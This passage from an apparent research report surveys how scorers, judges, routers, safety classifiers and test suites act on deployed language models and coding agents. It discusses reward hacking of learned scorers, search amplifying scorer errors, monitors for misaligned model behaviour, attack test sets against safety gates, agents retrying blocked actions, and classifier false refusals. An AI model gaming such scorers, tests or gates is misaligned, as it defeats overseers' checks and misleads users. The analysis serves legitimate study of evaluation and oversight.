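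In none of these tests did the step scores change what the policy wrote, because the system used them only for best-of-n.

### Labels from rollouts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, used step scores to guide generation. They first trained a scorer for Google's PaLM 2 on Lightman and colleagues' public labels, but found it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n sampling. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM 2 writes differently.

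So they generated labels automatically, a method that an earlier project, Math-Shepherd, had used. Cut a solution off after step $t$, let the policy finish it $K$ times, and count how often it arrives at the known answer:

$$\hat v(x,s_{1:t})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{completion }k\text{ ends in the correct answer}\bigr]$$

If 12 of 16 completions sampled from a step succeed, the step gets 0.75. This method uses computation instead of paid human labelers. Human labelers judge whether the step is right, while a rollout label estimates how likely this policy is to succeed from there. A sound step on a hard problem can therefore score low, and an error can score high if the policy usually corrects it. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and it gives credit to completions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

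### One round of beam search

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once and uses the scorer to decide which ones to extend. Suppose the problem is to find how many bags a bakery fills if it bakes 6 trays of 8 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. With four beams and a width of two, the policy writes four candidate first steps, and the process reward model scores them. The scores in this example are invented.

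| First step | Score (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48 rolls baked | 0.91 | kept |
| 6 × 8 = 46 rolls baked | 0.58 | kept |
| 30 ÷ 3 = 10 bags' worth sold | 0.34 | dropped |
| 6 + 8 = 14 rolls baked | 0.06 | dropped |

With $N$ beams and width $M$, the harness keeps the top $N/M$ candidates, which here is two. The policy then writes $M$ next steps for each. From 48 rolls it might continue with "48 − 30 = 18 left" or "48 ÷ 3 = 16 bags", and from 46 rolls with "46 − 30 = 16 left" or "46 − 30 = 14 left". There are now four partial solutions again, which are scored in the next round.

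This round kept a line with a multiplication error and dropped a valid start, since 16 bags baked minus 10 sold also gives the right answer, 6. The line with the error may still be dropped in the next round, but the valid one is gone unless the policy happens to write it again. In Snell and colleagues' version, the search continues until the solutions end, up to a limit of 40 rounds. The system then adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

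Steering this way can move the output much further than best-of-n, which makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. Suppose the policy writes solution $y$, which has $T$ steps, with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The $N$ opening samples contain its first step $N$ times that step's probability, on average. Filtering can only remove copies, and each surviving copy gets $M$ continuations. The expected number of copies of $y$ at the end, and so the chance of returning it, is therefore at most

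$$N\,M^{T-1}\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

For five steps, 16 beams and a width of four, the factor is 4,096, compared with 16 for best-of-16, although the two methods generate about the same amount of text. Real searches may not approach this upper limit, but a modest beam search can still reach solutions that the policy would almost never write in 16 attempts, including ones that the scorer overrates.

### Results by difficulty

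Snell and colleagues sorted MATH test questions into five difficulty levels by how often PaLM 2 solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They compared search methods on budgets of up to 256 generations. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead search, in which the policy writes a few further steps before the scorer rates the current one, generally did worst for the same computation.

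The averages combine opposite trends at different difficulty levels. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. Snell and colleagues think the scorer's judgements on easy questions are mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies its errors. They found that some searches settled on repetitive steps with little content, or on solutions only one or two steps long. The short solutions appeared even though the score for a whole answer was the scorer's last prediction, not the product of its predictions for each step.

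Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 generations instead of 64. These figures exclude the computation needed to estimate each question's difficulty. At 2,048 samples per question, that estimate would take far more computation than the method saves, so a product would need a much less intensive way to make it.

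### Why DeepSeek's reasoning model went another way

A reasoning model does much of this work inside a single sample, writing out attempts, checks and corrections before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes how the company trained one. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules scored each answer by checking the final result or running the code against test cases, and the individual steps received no scores. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. With this method alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

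The finished R1 also adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. On competition problems from 2024, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Snell and colleagues needed an outside estimate of difficulty to allocate computation, whereas R1 learned to do this roughly in training. Selecting among samples did not make up for the lack of such training in GPT-4o. A majority vote over 64 samples raised its score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 averaged 79.8% with one sample.

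DeepSeek also tried process reward models, and explains why it dropped them in a short appendix without figures. It says that general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps, and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. It also considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned scorer is used in training, and says that retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the pipeline.

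Long reasoning makes the first of these problems worse. R1-Zero sometimes wrote "wait" partway through a solution and started again. A search that dropped every partial solution containing an error would also drop those that the model was about to correct.

DeepSeek's experiments with Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods used in AlphaGo, failed for related reasons. The team split answers into parts, searched over them with a model that estimated the value of each partial answer, and repeatedly trained both the policy and the value model on the results. Text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves. Limiting the number of continuations explored at each point could trap the search among poor answers, and a good enough value model was hard to train.

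These are negative results about training. In the same appendix, DeepSeek says that a process reward model is good at reranking finished answers or guiding a search, and that tree search can improve results at inference when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but it found the benefit small for the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Selecting among R1's samples could also still improve its accuracy. At least one of 64 samples was right on 90.0% of the AIME problems, and majority voting raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. R1's results therefore explain why a developer could do without step scoring, but they do not show that an operator would gain nothing by adding it.

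Secondary accounts can get basic facts wrong. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that R1 was trained with a stepwise reward model built on human labels, but DeepSeek states that it used no neural reward models, for steps or outcomes, on reasoning tasks.

### Step scorers since R1

Some of the largest reported gains from step scoring were published within weeks of R1. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat both R1 and OpenAI's o1 on that subset and on AIME 2024. The best search method again depended heavily on the policy, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem, so an operator who switches to a different model can't assume the same gains. Both benchmarks also consist of mathematics problems with answers that are easy to check.

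Newer scorers are often generative, meaning they give their verdicts as text. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a step by the probability that the scorer's next token is a marker for "no error", then multiplies the step scores, as in Lightman and colleagues' formula. GenPRM writes a rationale before it labels a step, so it can identify the error as well as lower the score. Such feedback can trigger a revision, as *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) notes in its account of recent search methods. The scorer then runs a revision loop as well as steering the search.

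A scorer that writes out its reasoning differs from a judge mainly in its special training, which may add little. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. A company that wants to check reasoning in its product may therefore find it easier to prompt a model it already runs.

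An agent's action, such as opening a file or running a search, is rarely right or wrong in itself, so researchers estimate its value from how the task eventually turns out, much as rollouts do for mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this approach but argues that a learned step scorer is as opaque and open to gaming as any other reward model, and proposes programmed checks on each step instead. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) tests a checker of this general kind on questions about financial reports. The checker validates intermediate arithmetic and the sources of citations while the system is answering, without access to the correct answer. Errors in addition and missing sources are much easier to define than a bad step in an open-ended argument.

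Some searches with a step scorer happen during training rather than in deployment. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where a step can fail because its logic is wrong or because the passage does not support it. The scorer guides a tree search that produces preference pairs for training the policy. The trained policy could then answer users in a single pass, without the search.

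Confirmed commercial examples are hard to find. *PROMISE* (2026) applies process reward models to test-time scaling in generative recommendation, which is closer to a consumer product than competition mathematics is. But the no-reward premise doesn't cover recommenders, so even a live deployment would be little evidence about chat assistants or coding tools.

### What technical reports establish about serving

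Technical reports are good evidence of how a developer trained a model and obtained its benchmark scores. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024 is its average accuracy over 64 separate samples, and DeepSeek reports the majority-vote score separately. R1 therefore reaches 79.8% without an evaluator choosing among its answers, and others can test that claim because the weights are public. An operator who downloads a model's weights gets a reward model only if the developer has published one too.

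DeepSeek's report also describes a judge that acts as a gate on the company's own service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, with a prompt listing eleven safety standards, and uses the verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange. On DeepSeek's own test set, with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the gate cut unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, while refusals rose from 1.9% to 87.3%. Those rates come from deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often the gate acts on ordinary traffic. An evaluator therefore does act on R1's outputs, at least on the official service as DeepSeek described it in 2025, but it does not steer or rank the reasoning.

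DeepSeek had a reason to describe the gate, because it was publishing safety scores with and without it. A developer has less reason to mention a scorer that played no part in training or in the published results, so a report that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that none runs. Even when a report describes serving, the details may have nothing to do with scorers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that reward models guided the reinforcement learning of specialist models, which the company then merged into one. The report's two headings under "Inference Framework" both concern the cache of intermediate results that saves the server from repeating calculations. An operator could add or remove a scorer without changing that cache.

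A developer also cannot be sure how others run its model. The acknowledgements in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, list 21 inference providers, 17 applications and seven gateways that pass requests between them. Each could add its own filter, judge or retry loop. Even on a developer's own service, two model names may lead to the same model. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that on DeepSeek's official service, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" both led to V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models.

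## What developers disclose about chat assistants and their premium modes

Developers now disclose little about how their chat assistants produce replies, though they do say that some premium modes run several attempts in parallel and that safety classifiers check much of the traffic. Google's researchers disclosed more in the years before ChatGPT, because their chatbots depended on choosing among several draft replies.

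### Ranking replies at Google

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. For each message, Meena generated 20 candidate replies with fairly high randomness, and the system returned the one to which Meena itself assigned the highest probability. Random sampling kept the replies varied, and the ranking removed many that made no sense.

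Crowd workers marked whether each reply was sensible and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies was about 10 points higher with 20 candidate replies than with one. With 400 candidates, a smaller percentage of replies were sensible than with 20, and the percentage that were specific was only slightly higher.

A model's own probability is a poor measure of quality. When Adiwardana and colleagues used beam search to find the most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", the top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?" and the third was "I don't like the ocean. I love it." Like majority voting, ranking by probability is a borderline case of an evaluator. The full version of their chatbot, Meena, also used two clear evaluators, a rule that discarded candidates repeating an earlier turn and a classifier that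 removed potentially toxic ones.

For LaMDA, a successor with 137 billion parameters, Google replaced probability with learned grades. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how crowd workers rated thousands of conversations and how the researchers then trained the model to predict those ratings as well as to write replies. At run time the system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and returned the remaining one with the highest value of

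$$3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

With these weights, a reply that is 10 percentage points less likely to be sensible must score 30 points higher on the other two grades combined to make up the difference. Grading took little extra compute, because the model had already processed the conversation and the candidate and had to process only a few more tokens. The version without this fine-tuning sampled 16 candidates and ranked them by probability and length.

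### A reward model in a live companion app

The Google papers measured quality with paid raters, while the company Chai Research tested selection on users of its own app, who chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and had it generate four replies to each user message. A reward model built on the much smaller GPT-2 scored the replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

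Chai took its labels from what users did after each reply, such as whether they kept chatting and whether they pressed the button to get a different reply, rather than paying people to label replies. In a 30-day A/B test, each of three reward models selected replies for a different group of new users, and a fourth group received replies without any selection. Retention is the share of users who were active on day 30, and all changes are relative to the group without a reward model.

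| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the differences between the first row and the other two are unlikely to be chance. A company that chose by conversation length alone would have picked the reward model that raised retention least of the three. Retention is itself a proxy, and the test did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off.

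In separate tests, conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 candidates than with 4, and 13.6% longer with 16, but Chai stayed with 4. Each doubling of the number of candidates doubled the cost of generation. Adding one second to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%.

Best-of-4 sampling shifts the policy's distribution by only 0.64 nats, which is weak optimisation pressure by the standards of the laboratory experiments, but here it raised retention by almost a third. A small statistical shift can therefore still change how people behave if the score tracks something they respond to.

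This evidence is limited because Chai was testing its own product and the paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" where one margin of error should be. GPT-J also hadn't been through preference training, so selection had more room to improve its responses than it would with a current assistant.

### Why ranking became less necessary

Preference training achieves in advance much of what a reward model does at inference. LaMDA's developers were already moving towards this when they used its graders to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 good ones, then trained the model to write similar replies. Irvine and colleagues likewise called best-of-n a first step towards reinforcement learning against their reward model.

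Khalaf and colleagues showed that training a policy on a score and selecting responses by that score can produce nearly the same outputs, so a developer who has done the training already has much of what selection would add. Training is a large one-time expense, whereas best-of-4 quadruples the text generated for every message. Scoring takes little compute by comparison. Chai's smallest reward model, for example, had about 2% as many parameters as its chatbot.

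Choosing among drafts also improves replies less after training, because the drafts already score well and may resemble one another. These reasons could lead a developer to stop ranking ordinary replies, but they do not establish when any particular company stopped, or that all of them did.

### An ordinary reply today

ChatGPT matters most for an estimate of frequency. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes a fast model that answers most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model to try different strategies and identify its mistakes before answering. The model does all of this within one sample, so it still counts as a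 single pass.

OpenAI mentioned parallel computation only for the Pro setting. This is fair evidence that the standard settings did not also draw several answers and choose among them, because if they had, parallel computation would have been an odd way to distinguish Pro.

A second clue is that a ChatGPT reply may start while the model is still thinking, with more detail following, as OpenAI explains in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page it revised through late 2026. An evaluator cannot choose among finished replies if the user is already reading part of one. The feature works at every level from Instant to Extra High but not in Pro, which would make sense if Pro has to wait for several attempts to finish. However, OpenAI does not give that reason, and Pro also runs on a different model. Even when text appears early, a system could have compared several hidden lines of reasoning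 before showing the first word.

OpenAI scores some ordinary replies after sending them. While testing GPT-5 on real traffic, it measured flattery in a random sample of responses and found 69% less of it among free users than with GPT-4o. This was offline evaluation, so the scores did not affect the replies. An ordinary chat reply is most likely a single sample from the policy, with safety checks around it but no ranking by quality.

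### OpenAI's Pro modes

The GPT-5 system card describes the Pro version as the reasoning model with "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute", meaning parallel computation at inference. The phrase does not specify how the parallel attempts are turned into one answer. The blog 4o4 AI quotes OpenAI using the same wording for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning mode set to "pro", and warns that this mode uses far more reasoning tokens. For GPT-5.6, OpenRouter described "deeper multi-pass reasoning" before a single final answer.

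Several mechanisms fit that description. The system could take a majority vote, but only on questions whose answers are short enough to compare for exact matches. A judge or a reward model could pick the best attempt. Or the model could read all the attempts and synthesize a new answer from them.

Synthesis is hard to classify as an evaluator role because the model in the final call decides which attempts to trust, as a judge does, but then writes its own answer. That answer need not match any of the attempts, so the guarantee that best-of-n makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single attempt does not apply. There is also no separate score to inspect.

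OpenAI's API has a multi-agent feature, introduced as a test version with GPT-5.6, in which one instance of the model coordinates several others in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI lists this feature separately from Pro mode for GPT-6 Astra, so it is not a reliable guide to how Pro mode works.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, which does this parallel work, to the ordinary reasoning model on 67.8% of more than 1,000 difficult prompts, and that GPT-5 pro made 22% fewer major errors. For comparison, a system that drew two independent answers and always returned the better one would beat a fresh single sample two times in three, which is close to the reported preference rate. GPT-5 pro may use many more attempts but combine them less well, and disagreement among the experts would also have pulled the preference rate towards 50%.

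A later test covered the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol (from least to most capable). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet*, Pro runs raised the pass rate on 129 genomics tasks from 16.5% to 23.6% for Luna, from 23.3% to 28.5% for Terra and from 28.7% to 31.5% for Sol. The weaker models gained more, as Gao and colleagues also found for best-of-n. OpenAI's paper gives average token counts for the standard runs but not for the Pro runs, so outsiders cannot calculate the gain per unit of computation.

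OpenAI did not repeat its GPT-5 safety evaluations in the parallel setting. It considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies". If the setting is best-of-n, theory partly supports that judgement, because choosing among 16 answers makes a harmful one at most 16 times as common. That is still a large increase for a behaviour that the evaluator overrates, and the limit does not apply if the system combines several answers into a new one.

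In early December 2026, the newest version was GPT-6 Pro, which ran on GPT-6 Astra although the standard levels had moved to GPT-6.2. It was available in chat on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but not on Free, Go or Plus. Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* reported that OpenAI was cutting the $200 plan's limit from 200 GPT-6 Pro messages a week to 100, whereas everyday text chats on the free plan had no fixed limit. Parallel attempts therefore reach only a minority of ChatGPT's users, and only for some of their questions.

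### Deep Think and Grok Heavy

Google and xAI sell comparable modes. When Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in August 2025, it described a version of Gemini that generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before answering. A system that combines ideas, rather than picking a finished draft, can still score them along the way.

xAI had launched Grok 4 Heavy a month earlier for subscribers to its SuperGrok Heavy plan. It presented the mode as several agents that work on the same problem at once and then compare notes, which its founder Elon Musk likened to a study group. If the agents read one another's work, each can act as a judge of the others, and an error that persuades one of them may spread to the rest. Independent draws in best-of-n do not have that weakness. The comparison with a study group leaves open whether the agents vote, defer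 to one of their number or write the final answer together.

### Routers

A router decides which model will handle a request. It acts before there is any output to score, so it is not an evaluator in the strict sense, but it does put a learned estimate of quality to work at run time. One simple rule is

$$m^\star(x)=\arg\max_{m}\,\bigl[\hat q(x,m)-\lambda\,c(m)\bigr]$$

where $\hat q(x,m)$ is the predicted quality of model $m$'s answer to request $x$, $c(m)$ is the cost of running the model, and $\lambda$ sets how much the operator cares about cost. For a request to translate "good morning", the two models would do about equally well and the cheap one wins. For a proof, the gap in predicted quality may outweigh the extra cost.

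GPT-5 launched with a router of this general kind, which chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. The first two signals come from users' choices, so the router could in principle learn to favour the model users like over the one that is right. Preference-trained reward models raise a similar concern.

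However, the pressure is much weaker, because a router between two models can only choose which of them writes the answer. The chosen model then produces one sample as usual, so the router cannot search among possible answers for one that its estimate overrates.

OpenAI has also reduced quality routing in ChatGPT. In October 2026, it told Plus and Pro subscribers that Instant no longer switches to a higher thinking level for complex requests, even if they ask it to think harder. Free and Go users select a "Think" option themselves. In Business workspaces, OpenAI can still add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, unless the user changes the setting. Plus and Pro still had one form of automatic switching in October, which was for safety.

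### Content classifiers

Classifiers for prohibited content process far more traffic than any premium mode. They may check the user's request, the model's reply, or both. A classifier that checks only the request does not judge the model's output, so it resembles a router that chooses between the model and a refusal. One that checks the reply before or while the user receives it is a gate.

Which requests are checked varies by subject and product. DeepSeek said its gate for R1 ran a judge only after a keyword match. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that the reasoning model had "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" for biological risks. For GPT-5.6, it describes real-time checks and monitoring that may lead the system to refuse some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests or check them further.

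For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a different kind of monitor, which looks for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. It covers all outside customers' use of Astra that involves tool calls, and OpenAI says it comes at "significant compute cost". Such a monitor acts as a gate only if its flags can stop or change what the model is doing. If staff only review the flags later, the monitoring is offline evaluation.

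The Next Web (2026) put the added computation for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20%. Anthropic published a similar figure in early 2025 for a research version of its classifiers, which added 23.7% to inference computation. Both figures are far below the 300% that best-of-4 adds before any scoring. This difference helps explain why a company might check every reply but rarely generate several candidates and rank them.

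False refusals are harder to count. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the GPT-5.6 safeguards "can occasionally affect legitimate requests" but gives no rate. Anthropic reported that its classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If all of those added refusals were mistakes, the classifiers would wrongly block about one request in 260. The rate could still be high for some users, such as virologists whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

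### Does a gate count as a reward?

There is a good case that a service that screens every reply with a harm classifier runs a reward function on every reply. Like a reward model, a classifier is often a network trained on labelled examples to produce a number. If the service withholds every reply above some level of predicted harm, it in effect assigns each reply a reward of 1 or 0 and delivers only those that score 1. The score changes what people receive, and they get a bad result if it is wrong.

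The opposing argument is that a gate treats all the replies it passes alike, whether they pass barely or easily, so it does not push replies towards the extreme where scores are least reliable. If a gate replaces 1% of replies with a refusal, the blocked replies become impossible, and no reply except the refusal becomes more likely than it was under the policy.

The second argument is stronger for the dispute about robust rewards. Gates disprove the claim that no evaluator acts on deployed models, but an assistant with only a gate does not search for outputs that the gate overrates. The gate's errors are ordinary classification errors, which can be serious but do not get worse with more computation.

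If a harness keeps sampling after each refusal until a draft passes, the gate can shift the output as far as best-of-64 does on requests where nearly every draft fails. An average pass rate of 99% across all traffic can hide this, because a few kinds of request may still fail almost every time. A chat assistant usually stops after a refusal and waits for the user. Agents that use tools have more opportunity to retry, because they can try another action when one is blocked.

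## Coding agents: tests, candidate selection and the records they leave

A chat assistant usually writes one reply and waits for the user, but a coding agent keeps working, and the project's tests can run on its code between steps. This makes an outside check on the model's output easy to observe. Agents also leave session logs and pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, and researchers have begun to count what these records contain.

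### From the first edit to the last message

In the earlier example of the calendar function that crashes on 29 February, the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a shell command. The model outputs a call to change a line, and the harness makes the change and adds the result to the conversation. The model then outputs a call to run the tests. The harness runs them and appends their output, which might show that one test expected 1 March and got an error. The model processes that output like any other text in its input and proposes another edit. Once the model writes a message that calls no tool, the harness stops and shows that message to the user.

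OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, describes the agent working in a cycle that ends when the task is complete or the user cancels. This stopping rule doesn't mention tests, so whether the agent runs them depends on its training and instructions.

Since Codex launched in May 2025, OpenAI has both trained and instructed it to run tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train the first model behind Codex to run tests repeatedly until they pass. The default instructions also cover AGENTS.md, a file in which a project keeps advice for agents. If the file lists checks, Codex must run all of them after its last change and "make a best effort" to see that they pass, even if it has only edited documentation. Users can still tell Codex to skip the tests, and OpenAI asks them to review the code themselves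 before they run it.

### Is a test result a reward?

While an agent serves a user, a test verdict changes no weights, so it is not a reward in the training sense, but the test suite still acts as an evaluator. How much influence it has depends on the stopping rule. Write $h_t$ for everything in the conversation after step $t$, $y_t$ for the code at that point, and $v(y_t)=1$ if the suite passes. The usual agent stops by its own choice, while a stricter harness could insist on a pass:

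$$\text{usual: stop with probability }\pi_\theta(\text{stop}\mid h_t)\qquad\qquad\text{enforced: stop at the first }t\text{ with }v(y_t)=1$$

A coding agent usually decides for itself when to stop, so it may hand over code that fails a test and say so, or keep working after every test has passed. If training has taught the model to continue whenever tests fail and finish when they pass, users receive much the same code as they would from a loop that enforces this rule. Turner's description of a policy as a bundle of habits fits such an agent, but one of those habits is to keep editing until the tests pass, which amounts to a search against the test suite. Completion checks, such as the /goal command in some coding tools, take part of the stopping decision away from the policy.

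Many of the scripts that agents write to test their work print results without checking whether they are correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Five of the models wrote enough test files to compare, and in those files, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which raise an error if a condition does not hold. A script is an evaluator only if it checks the result itself, as an assertion does. A script that only prints the day after 28 February leaves the model to decide whether the date is correct.

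*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two Amazon researchers (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), measured how much coding agents gain from an outside verdict on their work. The researchers turned the histories of 140 real projects into chains of 20 requests, each building on whatever code the agent had left behind. Hidden tests graded the agent's work on every request, but the agent did not see the results. Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average. The average rose to 59% when the researchers told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed and allowed one repair.

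Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. But the share of chains with a broken test also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, so some repairs probably damaged working code.

### How often agents run tests

On set tasks, some products run tests every time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents. The tool calls were readable for two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and both ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps examined. The tasks asked for new tests, which probably raised the rate. In *EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the open model Kimi-K2 wrote tests, ran them and refined its patch in 440 of 500 runs (88%) on SWE-bench Verified.

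Models vary widely in how often they write new tests. Chen and colleagues measured this in a simple harness whose prompt recommended testing edge cases but otherwise left the model to decide whether to write tests.

| Model | Runs in which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |
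| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.2's 2.4% covers only test files that the agent wrote, so the model may have tested more often by running the project's existing tests. Agents that wrote test files ran them about five times per solved issue and more than six times per unsolved one.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant, although the prompt change substantially affected how much computation three of the models used. The tests these models wrote therefore seem to have had little effect on whether the final patch was correct.

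The harness also affects whether agents run tests. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark that also compares harness prompts, reports that Codex's prompt instructs the model to "proactively run tests, lint" when it works without asking for approval. Captured instructions from Claude Code emphasize reporting failed tests and skipped steps honestly. The instructions alone are a poor guide to behaviour, since Claude Code ran the tests just as reliably as Codex in the 288 steps above.

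Records of real projects cover far more work, but in less detail. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined pull requests that five coding agents opened on popular GitHub projects. The share that added or changed a test file grew from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex accounted for more than two-thirds of the July total, and its own rate rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed near a third. These figures don't measure how often agents run tests, because an agent can add or change a test file without running it, or run a project's whole test suite without changing a test file.

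*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform, nearly all of them by GitHub's own Copilot agent, in 40,565 public repositories. Shell interaction, which includes any test runs, makes up 37.4% of the 28 million tool calls. The first analysis does not separate test runs from other shell commands, but anyone can do so with the published data. Code review and scanning tools account for 2.1% of the calls, or about one call per session on average.

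In the same logs, a failed run of a project's automated workflow triggered about 12,000 sessions, or 1.9%. These workflows often build and test the code. In these cases, the decision to send the work back came from outside the agent and not from the policy.

### When a person picks the winner

Coding agents usually make one attempt at a task, with access to tests, and users who want more attempts normally have to ask for them. OpenAI added such an option to Codex in June 2025 and called it Best-of-N. According to the company's announcement, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, Codex can produce several responses to one task so that the user can "pick the best approach".

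Unlike the algorithm of the same name, the feature leaves the choice to a person. The tests may still have shaped each patch. If four attempts have each gone through a loop with the same weak test suite, the user chooses among patches that may all have been adjusted to pass it.

Developers also get several attempts at the same task without a special feature. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) gathered 7,581 Copilot pull requests and read 20 closely. Developers often assigned the same issue to Copilot several times and received a separate pull request for each attempt. A sample of 20 is too small to tell how common this is.

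### Cursor's judge

Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, automated part of the choice between candidate solutions in version 2.2, released in December 2025. When a user ran several agents in parallel, a judge evaluated every solution once all the agents had finished, and Cursor marked one as the best with a comment explaining why. A staff member wrote that the judge analysed the logic of each solution and explored the codebase to check that the solution was correct. The judge did not specifically optimise for code size, style or cost.

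As announced, the judge recommended a solution, but the user could still compare it with the others. This gives the judge less control than best-of-n, in which the user never sees the losing drafts, though the result is the same for a user who always accepts the recommendation.

Some users never saw a verdict from the judge. In the forum thread *How to access multi-agent judging?*, one user wrote a month after the release that no review had appeared in any parallel run, and later that waiting a day and restarting more than three times had not helped. A reply cited a known display bug. In the launch thread, others could not find out how to run several agents, and one said that the judge failed with models served through Amazon Bedrock. A few complaints cannot establish how often the judge failed, but they are a reason not to infer from a release announcement that the judge was in use.

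Cursor 3 replaced this arrangement by early April 2026. Cursor's changelog deprecates the earlier best-of-n selection in the editor and adds a command, /best-of-n, that runs one task on several models. Comments from a parent agent replace the earlier automated verdict, and users get them only if they type the command. They can then pick one result or ask the agent to merge several. Users complained that the new commands were slow, used extra tokens and sometimes changed the wrong copy of the code.

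Cursor has also used automated judges in its larger experiments. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that an early swarm of coding agents included a judge, and that Cursor tried reviewers with different information for a newer swarm. One read the worker's whole transcript, another saw only the output, and a third saw only the codebase. None caught every problem, but their combined judgement was more reliable.

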